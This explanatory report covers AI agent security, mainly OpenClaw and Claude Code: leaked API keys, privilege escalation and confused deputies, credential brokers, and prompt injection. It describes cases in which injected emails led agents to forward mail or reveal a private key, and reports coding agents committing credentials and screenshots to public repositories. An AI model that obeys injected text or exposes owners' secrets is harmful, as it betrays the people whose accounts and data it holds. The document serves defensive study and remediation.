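# Vulnerability classes in AI agents: leaked API keys, privilege escalation and injection through connected chat apps

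## How agents hold keys, take orders by chat and act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Besides writing text as a chatbot does, an agent can open files, run commands, send messages and change records in other systems. It does this through tools, which are actions the software lets the model request. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, divide the usual design into planning (splitting a task into steps), memory (keeping information between exchanges) and tool use (calling outside functions for whatever the model cannot do by writing text). The agent works in a loop. The model requests an action, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and requests the next action, until it has an answer to give.

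An agent needs access to other systems to be useful, so it holds credentials, which are secrets such as passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right of access. Many owners give it orders through chat apps they already use, such as Slack, Telegram and WhatsApp. This arrangement can fail in several ways. The agent's credentials can leak. Someone can get the agent to do something they aren't allowed to do, which is privilege escalation. Or the model can follow text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction, which is prompt injection.

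Companies have quickly expanded the access they give agents. According to *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), Anthropic now routinely gives its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. Anthropic's engineers divide the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents become more capable.

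### OpenClaw, the best documented case

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes orders through chat apps. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, built the first version as a weekend project and released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, a pun on Claude. After Anthropic's lawyers asked for a different name, the project became Moltbot in January 2026 and OpenClaw by the end of that month. By then it had over 100,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to OpenClaw's announcement of the new name. On 15 February, Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that Steinberger was joining OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, promised continued support for OpenClaw under a foundation. Steinberger wrote on his site, steipete, that he wanted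 to build an agent even his mother could use, and that this would take a lot more thought about safety. The foundation is now an American non-profit with paid staff. OpenAI is a major donor, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, according to OpenClaw's account of the foundation's launch.

OpenClaw was a good target for security researchers because anyone can read its code and test a copy without asking permission, and because it grew much faster than its defences. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) note in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that it passed 200,000 stars within weeks of the January relaunch, while it had no mature process for handling reports of flaws. By mid-April, researchers had filed 470 advisories, or published notices of security flaws, against it. Stanislav Fort, chief scientist of the security company AISLE, complained in February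 that millions of people were running OpenClaw and very few were auditing it. Fort was also advertising AISLE's own bug-finding system in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, but the many advisories filed in the following weeks suggest that many flaws were still undiscovered.

The record of known flaws is extensive but uneven, and most of it dates from early 2026. OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, added stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions, approval controls and secrets handling, according to Franzen (2026) in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*. A flaw from February is therefore good evidence of how such systems fail, but not of what a current copy will do. Outsiders also cannot read a closed product's code in the same way, so it may have many flaws even if few are known. Many IT departments have acted without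 waiting for better data. Lin (2026), announcing a version of the software for companies in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, conceded that most organisations ban such agents by default.

### One request from start to finish

A hypothetical nine-person firm sells booking software to dentists and runs an AI assistant on a small server in its office. The assistant reads the team's Slack workspace and the customer support mailbox, and it can change the repository that holds the product's source code. It makes paid calls to a model using an API key, which is a credential that a program presents to an online service. Its parts follow OpenClaw's design as Suwansathit and colleagues describe it.

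A developer asks an agent in Slack to find the email a customer sent yesterday about the wrong date on her invoices, and to fix the problem.

Slack delivers the message to a channel adapter, the code that connects the agent to one chat app. The adapter checks the sender against an allowlist and refuses anyone who isn't on it. The developer is on the list, so the adapter works out which conversation the message belongs to and passes the message to the gateway, which receives connections and passes requests between the other parts of the system. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes a single gateway that holds the connections to all the chat apps. The owner's control programs and any paired phones or laptops also connect to it. By default, it listens only for connections from the machine it runs on.

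The gateway passes the message to the agent runtime, which assembles the context window, all the text the model reads before it chooses its next step. The runtime puts the standing instructions, the text of any installed skills (add-on packages of instructions and code) and the earlier conversation before the new message. It then sends the full text, with the API key, to the company that hosts the model.

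The model responds with a request to search the support mailbox. It cannot open the mailbox itself, so the request specifies a tool and the search details in a format that the software recognises. The software fetches the mailbox password from storage, logs in, finds the customer's email and adds its text to the context window. Then it calls the model again. The model requests the file that prints invoices, reads it and requests a correction. The software makes the correction and sends it to the repository, using the repository token. When the model writes a reply, the software sends it back through the gateway and the adapter to Slack. The developer sees only their own message and the reply, but the software has called the model several times and used four different credentials.

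OpenClaw's gateway forwards shell commands, the typed orders that control a computer directly, to a separate process on the user's machine. That process compares each command with an allowlist, checks whether anyone has approved it, and runs it. The command may run in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what running code can reach, or directly on the machine with access to every file. In the security guide that preceded version 2.0, the default for a single trusted owner was to run commands on the machine without asking anyone. OpenClaw's maintainers defend that default in the guide as a deliberate choice about ease of use.

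On the firm's assistant, the sensitive points lie as follows.

| Part | Secret involved | Outsiders' text coming in | Actions going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team chat | Slack token | Messages from guests; pasted and forwarded text | Posts and replies |
| Support mailbox | Mailbox password | Every email from a customer or a stranger | None, since the assistant only reads |
| Code repository | Repository token | Bug reports; code from other projects | Changes to the firm's product |
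| Model provider | API key | None directly | The whole context window, at the firm's expense |
| Office server | The files that hold all these credentials | Skills that someone downloads | Commands |

People tend to overlook the model provider. In *Don’t get pinched*, the security company Kaspersky reminds users that the agent sends every request, and all the data it processes, to whichever model they chose during setup. If a password ends up in the context window, it has already been sent to the model provider.

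In the mailbox row, the allowlist admitted the developer but never applied to the customer, because her words arrived as the result of a tool call that the developer's request had triggered. Something similar can happen inside the chat app. OpenClaw's maintainers distinguish between who may trigger the agent and whose text the model receives. By default, the model receives quoted replies and thread history even when their writers are not on the allowlist.

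### Why a key works for anyone who holds it

An API key is a long random string that a program sends with every request. The service looks up the string, finds the account it belongs to, does the work and bills that account. Ordinarily, nothing ties the string to the firm's server, the assistant or any person, so anyone with a copy can use it. The firm's own key keeps working after a theft, so the first sign of trouble may be the invoice.

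A program that connects to OpenClaw's gateway must use its own secret key to sign a random challenge that the gateway has just issued. An eavesdropper who records the signature cannot reuse it, because the gateway will not repeat that challenge. This protects the key while it is in use, but if the key is stored in a readable file, anyone who copies it can also sign challenges.

Key storage is a weak point in agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rated OpenClaw's storage a critical threat because the program kept login tokens, API keys and pairing credentials in unencrypted files. An attacker who could read the disk could take over the owner's accounts on every connected chat app. The Alliance recommended using the operating system's own keychain. OpenClaw's security guide shows where these credentials are stored. The WhatsApp login and the credentials for model providers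 are in separate places, while Slack and Telegram tokens are in the configuration or in the settings that the program receives when it starts. The program also writes session transcripts to disk, including any key that somebody pasted into the chat.

Agent software needs access to credentials to do its job. Unlike an ordinary server, it may also give the model a tool for reading files. Unless something separates the credentials from that tool, the model can read the file that contains the keys as easily as any other file.

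### Instructions and data in one stream

The context window mixes material with very different levels of authority. Suwansathit and colleagues list the operator's standing instructions, skill files, the conversation so far, and any file or tool output the agent has read during the current turn. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes. Developers mark which text came from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train models to give the operator's words more weight. But the marks are part of the same sequence and the extra weight is a learned tendency, so no mechanism in the model prevents a sentence in an email from working as an instruction.

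Ordinary mail software doesn't have this problem because its code determines what happens after it displays an email, regardless of the email's content. To misuse the software, an attacker who can't change the code has to find a bug in how it handles input. Suwansathit and colleagues contrast this with an agent, where the model's output directs the software, so any text that enters the context window could be used to control the agent.

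If the dentist's email about invoices ended with a paragraph asking the assistant for a second change to the code, the model would have to judge from the wording and the setting that the paragraph was only part of a complaint. It would often judge correctly. If it did not, the software would receive a properly formed request to change the repository, with nothing to show that the idea came from the customer and not from the developer. When Steinberger renamed the project in January 2026, he called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry.

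### What the attacker gains

A line of malicious code in the firm's repository could have several causes. A thief may have copied the repository token and submitted the change from another continent, without involving the assistant. A guest in the Slack workspace may have told the assistant to add the code, which was possible because the adapter failed to apply the allowlist. Or the model may have followed instructions in an email, even though every check worked. The damage is the same in each case, but the fixes are different, so it makes sense to sort flaws by what the attacker gained: a secret, authority beyond the rules, or influence over the model's choices.

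A leaked secret gives the attacker a credential. A vulnerability belongs to this class if the attacker could still get in somewhere with the agent switched off. Fort mentions a breach at Moltbook, a social network built on OpenClaw, that exposed 32,000 agent credentials from the site's database. Anyone who obtained a working credential could use it without fooling a model or bypassing an allowlist. The owner's remedy is to cancel the credential and issue a new one.

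Privilege escalation means gaining the power to do something that the rules deny to the person or program asking. A flaw belongs to this class if the rules, properly enforced, would have refused the request. OpenClaw's connection to Twitch, a live-streaming site, let owners list the people who could command the agent, but the software did not enforce the list, so other users in the chat could give it orders. AISLE reported the flaw, and a patch fixed it. Nobody had stolen a key, and the model had treated the orders like any others it received. Fort observes that most of AISLE's findings in OpenClaw were of this type, and that separate pieces of code each decided whether a caller was authorised and could each be manipulated into wrongly approving one.

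Prompt injection gives an attacker influence over a model, which chooses differently than it would have without the attacker's text. Kaspersky describes an experiment in which William Peltomäki, a Reddit user, emailed himself instructions that led his agent to pass emails from the "victim" to the "attacker" without asking for confirmation. The agent could already read and send mail, so it needed no new permissions. Peltomäki gained influence over what the model did next, and although private messages leaked, they were not credentials.

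The line between escalation and injection is debatable. An outsider whose email gets an agent to change the firm's code has done something the firm would never let him do directly. Computer scientists call the agent in this case a confused deputy, meaning a program that can be led to use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. On that view, every successful injection of this sort is also an escalation. OpenClaw's maintainers draw a narrower line. They usually close reports that show only prompt injection, and ask for proof that something also got past a login, a policy, an approval or the sandbox. Their line is better for repairing software, because developers can fix a broken check at a specific place in the code, but it does little to help the firm. It also skews the evidence. Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the context window, which probably reflects what the project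 accepts as a flaw more than how often injection succeeds.

Whether a request counts as privilege escalation can depend on whose rules apply. OpenClaw's maintainers advise owners to treat everyone who can message an agent as sharing all of that agent's powers. Suppose a firm's bookkeeper, who has no login for the repository, asks the agent in Slack to change the code, and it does. She has escalated her privileges under the firm's rules, perhaps without noticing, even though nothing has gone wrong under OpenClaw's.

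Real incidents often belong to two classes at once. Matvey Kukuy, chief executive of Archestra.AI, sent an email containing injected instructions to an inbox that an OpenClaw agent could read, then asked the agent to check the mail. According to Kaspersky, the agent gave him a private key from the machine. This was both a prompt injection and a leaked secret, and each needs its own fix. Replacing the key stops the stolen copy from working but leaves the agent exposed to the next injected email, which a mail filter would have to catch.

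An attacker can also gain both secrets and authority without injection. OpenClaw trusted connections from its own machine without a login. Some owners ran it behind a misconfigured reverse proxy, a relay that forwards outside traffic, which made visitors from the internet look like local ones. Kaspersky reports that the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly obtained Anthropic API keys, Telegram tokens and months of chat history, and could run commands with full administrator rights.

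A flaw in how OpenClaw protected its own settings combined injection with privilege escalation. *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes a tool that let an agent change the gateway's configuration. Developers kept a list by hand of the settings the model must not touch, but they didn't keep it up to date as the program gained new settings. A model influenced by injected text, if it had access to this owner-only tool, could then make lasting changes to how OpenClaw ran commands, used the network and forwarded credentials. A list of the settings the model may change would have been safer over time, because each new setting would have been blocked until somebody allowed it.

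## Leaked API keys: where they escape and how to keep them from the agent

A secret leaks when it reaches someone who should not have it, even if that person means no harm. If a developer publishes a file containing a password, the developer can't prove that nobody opened it, so the only safe course is to treat the password as stolen.

Misusing a key without stealing it is a separate problem. Suppose a stranger's email gets the dental software firm's assistant to make thousands of pointless calls to its model. The firm gets the same bill as it would after a theft, but the stranger never sees the API key. Replacing the key wouldn't help, because the assistant would use the new one in the same way.

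### How many secrets leak

Developers were accidentally publishing passwords long before they used AI agents. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), people added 28.65 million new secrets to public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before and the largest yearly increase the company has recorded. GitGuardian sells software that detects leaked secrets, so it benefits from large totals. Totals also vary a great deal with the counting method. GitHub counted more than 39 million leaked secrets in 2024, while GitGuardian's growth rate implies about 21 million for that year. GitGuardian also concedes that a secret that still works isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a valid key might only give access to an empty test account.

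AI-assisted coding probably explains some of the growth, mostly because it produces more code. GitGuardian's press release reports 43% growth in public commits (saved sets of changes to a repository). If secrets grew by only 34%, secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Coding agents may still leak more secrets than people would on the same work. A summary of the report on the developer news site daily.dev, *GitGuardian reports an 81% surge of AI service leaks*, gives a leak rate of 3.2% for commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against a baseline of 1.5%. That comparison doesn't account for differences in the work, and someone who uses Claude Code to connect five online services handles more keys than someone who corrects a spelling mistake by hand.

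GitGuardian found more than 24,000 secrets tied to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. That is less than a tenth of 1% of 28.65 million, but it comes from MCP's first full year of wide use. GitGuardian also found that 28% of incidents arose entirely outside code repositories, in Slack, Jira and similar workplace tools, so an assistant that reads a team's Slack can come across keys that nobody meant to give it.

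### Settings files and saved approvals

Plain-text settings files like OpenClaw's can hold many keys. An owner who connects five tools through MCP may have five entries in one file, each with its own key. Anyone who gets the file gets all five keys, and the owner may accidentally expose it by publishing the project folder that contains it.

Some developers instead use environment variables, settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. This keeps a key out of the project folder, but the program's own tools can still reach it. Researchers at Microsoft found this weakness in a version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub, where it may read bug reports and proposed changes from strangers. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment in which the agent's shell commands ran, but the tool for reading files lacked that protection and could read the key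 to Anthropic's API from a system file. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128. When a key is kept in the same place as the agent's tools, it is easy to protect one tool and miss another.

Secrets can also leak, less obviously, through Claude Code's approval prompts. By default, the program asks before it runs most shell commands. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in a settings file in the project folder. The rule is sometimes a general pattern and sometimes the exact command, including any password in it.

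The Hacker News' *Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) explains why this record ends up in public. To keep the file private, Claude Code tells Git, the software most developers use to record and share code, to ignore it in every project on that computer. It does this the first time it writes such a file. But the instruction doesn't apply on a colleague's computer, and it has no effect on a file that someone has already committed.

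Apiiro, a software security company, searched public GitHub for the file and published its results in early November 2026. It found 104,185 copies, and 1,122 of them (about 1.1%) held a total of 1,379 different secrets. Apiiro counted a value as a secret only if an AI reviewer agreed and the value either matched a known key format or was a password or token next to the address of a public server. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database, and 23 were keys to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The owners included 63 organisations, one of them a database company that had exposed an administrator-level key to its own cloud.

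Apiiro did not test whether any of the secrets worked, which is reasonable because trying a stranger's password would have been a break-in. An unknown share may therefore have expired or never have been real, though one company that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had been live. The count may also be too low, because the search would have missed a password that had neither a recognisable format nor a server address beside it.

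The 1.1% is also not the chance that a Claude Code user will leak a secret, because it excludes files that Git ignored, which never reached GitHub, and files in private repositories, which Apiiro could not see. The average also hides a large difference between light and heavy users. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the study, reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. The file grows with every approval, so the people who rely on the agent most are the most likely to have a real secret in it.

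Deleting the file doesn't undo the leak, because Git keeps old versions. Apiiro found 734 secrets only in repositories' history, usually because the owner had deleted the file. Other people's copies of 74 repositories preserved the same secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,160 more secrets across history, shared team settings and saved chat transcripts, which brings the total to 2,539.

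It isn't clear how often a person decided to publish the file. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit naming Claude as co-author had changed the file. Apiiro infers that Claude itself often commits the file. Some of those commits may have followed an instruction to save everything in the folder, in which case the developer and the agent each assumed that the contents were harmless.

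The program's design matters more here than the choice of model. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Of the 16 coding agents it examined, only Claude Code saved complete commands this way by default. The head of Claude Code at Anthropic responded that the company was considering a way to remove secrets from the file, according to the Japanese site IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存* (2026).

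The same file had turned up months earlier on npm, a public registry where developers publish JavaScript code for others to install. The AI security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 npm packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of them contained the file, and 33 of the files held live credentials. That rate, one in 13, is about seven times Apiiro's, though 33 is a small number and the two companies used different tests for a secret. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* credits the discovery to Kirill Efimov, who had noticed the files in published packages and posted about them on LinkedIn. Lakera's researchers warned that ordinary secret scanners often miss these credentials because they are inside shell commands, in a file that few people knew to check.

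### Logs, screenshots and the agent's own work

Developers use logs to diagnose problems, but a log that records whole requests also records the keys inside them. In November 2026 an intruder got into servers at NEAR AI, a company that runs models for others, through a flaw in the open-source software that served the models. Two customers' API keys were in the logs, according to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), and the company revoked them. Storing their own copies securely would not have protected these customers, because an online service has to receive a key to check it.

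Agents can also leak screenshots. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that agents posted internal screenshots from more than 300 organisations, including billing records. A screenshot of a settings page can show a key, and a scanner that searches text for key formats won't find it in an image.

An agent can also put a secret into whatever it writes. Together AI, another company that runs models for customers, kept samples of customers' prompts in a private repository for testing. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that an AI coding agent committed a credential for that repository while working on one of the company's public projects. An outsider found the credential and downloaded the samples, most of which came from four days in June and July 2026.

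Customers' prompts also contained secrets. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider then tested those in the samples. So one careless commit exposed the credentials of people who had never worked with Together AI's agent or heard of its repository. The company disclosed the incident on 21 November, more than four months after the last of those dates.

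### Gateways left open to the internet

Some owners change OpenClaw's default and open the gateway to the internet so they can reach the agent from elsewhere. Others expose it by accident, as happened with the installations Jamieson O'Reilly found. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 21,639 OpenClaw instances reachable from outside on 31 January 2026, the week the program suddenly became famous.

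A scanner of this kind contacts a very large number of addresses and recognises a program by its reply, but does not try to get in. A gateway it finds may require a login and be reasonably safe, or it may be a test machine with no keys on it, or a decoy that a researcher has set up to study attackers. The count can include one owner twice, can miss a gateway that replies in an unusual way, and does not show whether anyone has broken in. A figure from January is also a poor guide to December, because new versions have come out since and there are far more users. The count is best read as a rough measure of how many owners had left a gateway where strangers could try to break in. It leaves out attacks that steal a gateway's token through a web link, which do not need an open gateway.

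A single leak can also expose many keys. The Moltbook breach came from one misconfigured database. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found 1.5 million API tokens in it, along with 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, according to an article on longform.social. Fort mentioned far fewer agent credentials, 32,000, perhaps because the two figures count different things.

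### Prompts sent to model providers

Users themselves send some of the secrets that reach model providers. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* gives the example of a developer who pastes a failing request, including its key, into the chat to ask why it fails. Software can also send more than the user expects. Sonar describes how a security researcher caught Grok Build, a coding agent from the AI company xAI, uploading developers' entire repositories to cloud storage. The researcher had planted a fake API key and database password in a settings file, and both appeared unaltered in the traffic.

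Under a strict reading of the definition, this is a leak even if the provider behaves perfectly, because the provider needs the key to its own service but doesn't need the firm's Slack token. In practice, most companies accept the risk because they trust the provider. That trust is harder to justify when requests pass through several companies. Aggregators such as OpenRouter forward customers' requests to whichever company runs the chosen model, and each company along the way can read the whole prompt and response.

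HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, tested how far such chains can be trusted. From July to November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing bait such as unique web links, passwords and AWS keys for empty accounts. Each fake secret went into only one prompt to one provider (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*), and Moore controlled whatever it appeared to open. If anyone tried a key, he could tell which prompt they had read and which provider he had sent it to.

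Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that intruders had got into three providers. According to Constantin (2026) in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, none of the three knew until Dragos told them, although the earliest breach went back to mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, and with them a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, looked for more credentials and attempted to add their own users. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly took those too.

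Some of the stolen prompts were sent under a "zero data retention" setting, in which a provider agrees not to routinely store prompts after processing them. This limits what a later intruder can find on disk, but an attacker already inside can copy prompts as they pass through. Moore wrote that "a privacy flag doesn't help" in that case.

Other leaks required no intruder. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), from the anoni.net community, describes a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest reseller. Any reseller could keep customers' prompts by turning on logging. Some of the resellers Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections trying the bait logins one at a time.

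In Dragos's findings, a login with a bait key is stronger evidence than a visit to a bait link, because it shows that a person or program read the prompt and tried to use what was in it. A link visit shows only that some machine read the prompt and followed the link. Dragos found that one Chinese AI lab's systems had visited the links in more than half of the prompts the lab received, including about two-thirds of those marked as private. Such visits can happen without theft. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from forwarded requests and opened some of them automatically. It found no sign that the prompts themselves had reached outsiders. However, the monitoring had processed requests whose senders had asked for no retention, and had stored the links.

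Three is a minimum, because a thief who read the prompts for business secrets and ignored the keys would not have set off any alarm. Calculating the risk per provider or per prompt would require knowing how many providers Dragos tested and how it spread the prompts among them. Dragos did not name the three providers, so customers could not check whether they had used one. It also sells security services, like every company that has produced a large count in this field.

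OpenRouter's response supports the main finding. The company announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (providers' access points for particular models), some as a precaution. OpenRouter reported no breach of its own systems and said it would adapt Moore's method to run such checks continually. It also linked to notices from three companies, including Together AI. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* that Fireworks AI, which also runs models for other businesses, disclosed a second security incident that month. It had exposed some conversations with the AI features of Notion, a note-taking service.

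### Rotation and short-lived tokens

Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one and cancelling the old one. Apiiro's researchers advise owners of a leaked file to rotate every secret it has ever held before they clean anything up. Once the service rejects the old key, the copies in Git's history and in strangers' repositories are harmless. If the owner cleans up first, the key keeps working in the meantime, and the owner may think the problem is over. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI-Generated Code* (2026) warns that even a thorough purge can leave a copy somewhere.

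Many owners never rotate leaked keys. According to daily.dev's summary, 64% of the valid secrets that GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in 2026. In half of the repositories where Apiiro found a secret, the file had been public for at least 217 days. Part of the problem is that owners must first know about the leak. Dragos recommends that developers use Moore's method themselves, placing fake credentials among their real ones and treating any use of the fakes as an incident. GitHub blocks some commits that contain recognisable keys before they become public.

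Rotating keys on a fixed schedule helps less than it appears to. A key stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its life left. With rotation every 90 days, that is 45 days, and the thieves in Dragos's study needed only hours. A token that expires after one hour would give a thief 30 minutes on average, and many of the tokens in a stolen log or an old settings file would have expired before anyone found them. Such short-lived tokens would stop a thief who reads through last month's prompts, but might not stop one whose program tries each key as it arrives.

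However, the service that issues these short-lived tokens must verify that the agent is entitled to one. If the agent proves this with a permanent password in its settings file, a thief can steal the password and use it to request tokens. Short-lived tokens work when the lasting credential is stored somewhere the agent can't read. They work better still if each is narrowly scoped, meaning that it permits only certain actions on certain data, because a thief who uses one before it expires can then do little with it.

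### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a separate program that adds the real key to the agent's request, so the agent never sees the key. On the dental software firm's server, the broker would handle a change to the product's code as follows.

1. The firm's administrator gives the repository token to the broker, which runs outside the agent's sandbox. The administrator also lists the addresses to which the broker may send that token.
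2. The agent receives a placeholder, a string that opens nothing.
3. When the model requests a change to the code, the agent software prepares a request to the repository and puts the placeholder where the token would go.
4. The request has to pass through the broker to leave the sandbox. The broker reads the destination and compares it with the administrator's list.
5. If the destination is on the list, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on over an encrypted connection. Otherwise it sends nothing.
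6. The broker returns the repository's reply to the agent, after making sure that the reply doesn't repeat the token.

If Together AI's agent had held only a placeholder, it could not have published the credential. The broker is equally effective against most of the other ways keys leak, provided the owner uses it for every key.

| Route | What the broker prevents | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
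| Settings files | The agent's files hold only placeholders | Keys in the broker's own store, if someone breaks into it |
| Saved approvals | A saved command contains a placeholder | Passwords that users type into commands themselves |
| Logs and screenshots | The agent's own records contain no real key | Keys in the logs of the service that receives them |
| The model's output | The model has no brokered key to repeat | Keys that the model finds in Slack or in an email |
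| An open gateway | A visitor can't copy brokered keys | Anything the agent can read, if the visitor can give it orders |
| Prompts | Brokered keys for other services never reach the provider | Keys that users paste in, and all other private data |

A broker also keeps many keys in one place, which makes it a better target than any single settings file. But it is a much smaller program than an agent, and it doesn't need to read emails, install skills or interpret free-form text. Its owner also has only one key store to protect and one set of rules to get right.

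### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

The design depends mainly on the comparison in step 4, because without it the broker would attach the real key to a request for any server, including a thief's. A flaw in Docker Sandboxes shows how this comparison can fail while the rest of the design works as intended.

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in isolated virtual machines and uses a broker of the kind just described to keep real keys outside them. Developers can install third-party "kits", or packaged configurations for an agent. Each kit lists the services it needs and the internet domains that should receive their keys. From version 0.43.0, released in September 2026, the software prompted the developer to approve such a request and recorded the approved domains.

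Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that the software never used that record. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026) reports that when a request went out, the software checked only whether the developer had approved the service by name. It then took the destination from the current version of the kit. A kit's publisher could get approval for a legitimate destination and change it in a later update, and the software would send the developer's key to the new address without asking again. The approval remained in effect even after the sandbox was deleted.

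Kennedy confirmed this with a dummy key and a test server on his own machine. He tested one of the thirteen built-in integrations that share the same code. Nobody has reported a real attack, and Docker fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-136998) in version 0.55.0 at the end of November.

This flaw counts as a leak because it would have given an attacker a secret, although its cause was a faulty permission check. The fault in OpenClaw's protection of its own settings arose because developers had let a list fall out of date. Docker's list, however, was correct, and the developer had every reason to think it was in force. The log recorded the connection as allowed and did not show that a key had been sent with it. A developer who used third-party kits on an affected version therefore can't rule out a leak by reading the log, and would be prudent to rotate the keys as well as install the update.

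Kennedy rated the flaw's severity at 6.9 out of 10 under the newest version of the standard scoring system, while Docker rated it at 5.6. They disagreed about whether to count the harm to the online account behind a stolen key. Leaving that harm out seems hard to defend for a product meant to keep keys from being stolen. By default, every sandbox on a machine also shared the same stored keys, so a thief who got a key through a minor experiment would have had the one the developer used for everything else. A stolen GitHub token would typically have let the thief change the developer's repositories.

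Even a broker that checks every destination correctly can't determine why the agent sent a request. If a customer's email tricks the dental software firm's assistant into adding a harmful line to the product, the request goes to the firm's own repository, which is on the approved list, so the broker adds the real token and the repository accepts the change. The agent can also copy private data to an approved destination that outsiders can read, such as a public repository. The broker would allow that request too, and the data would leak even though the token stayed secret.

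## Privilege escalation: when an agent does what the asker may not

Even if the dental software firm put its repository token behind a flawless broker, its bookkeeper could still change the product's code by asking the assistant in Slack.

A user's request to an agent is privilege escalation only if the rules, properly enforced, would have blocked it, so judging a case requires finding the rule that applies. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses defines the underlying fault similarly. As quoted in VulDB's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX prior 2025-02 Dialogflow Service Agent privileges management*, the software "does not properly assign, modify, track, or check privileges for an actor", which gives that actor unintended control. However, a program's developers and the firm that runs it may intend different things, and much of the argument about agents comes from this difference.

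### Four problems with one name

Security writers use the term for four problems that need different remedies.

The most familiar form of privilege escalation is a software flaw that gives somebody a higher role. OpenClaw reserves some powers for the agent's owner, such as changing the gateway's configuration and scheduling tasks. *Claw Chain* (2026), by the data security company Cyera, reports that the gateway required a valid token but didn't check a program's claim to be acting for the owner against the login behind the request. Any program on the machine that had a token could therefore act as the owner. OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-44118) in April.

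In a sandbox escape, code that should stay inside a closed environment reads or writes something outside it. The remedy is a stronger boundary. Even a perfect system of roles would not help, because the escape doesn't change anyone's role.

Some agents have too much access from the start. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, examined agents on Google's Vertex AI platform and found that the default permissions were far too broad. The researchers took over a single agent's service account and used it to reach privileged data in the customer's project and restricted source code in a project belonging to Google. Broad permissions determine how much an attacker gains from any other flaw, but they aren't an escalation in themselves, because no rule denied the agent anything.

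The confused deputy is the hardest of the four to recognise. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, described a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, which translated programmers' code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the staff gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, and it overwrote the billing records.

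Hardy insisted that the compiler's code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when the staff added the permission. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a way to choose between the two, but some programs soon needed authority from more than two sources. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, until one version contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

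Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging notes would have to supply one for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

### The bookkeeper's request

If only developers may change the firm's code, the bookkeeper has found a confused deputy, because the software uses the assistant's single repository token for whoever is asking. The adapter correctly admitted her, since the firm wants her to ask the assistant about invoices. The software did not give her a higher role, and nothing escaped from a sandbox. The assistant's access isn't excessive either, at least when a developer is asking.

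The same events would be harmless if the firm's owner had told everyone to ask the assistant for small corrections, because the bookkeeper would then have had permission. But a firm of nine people may have no such rule. The repository's list of logins shows who may sign in, but not whether a colleague may ask one of them to make a change. A human developer who received the bookkeeper's request could check with somebody first. The assistant might do the same, but nothing in the software requires it.

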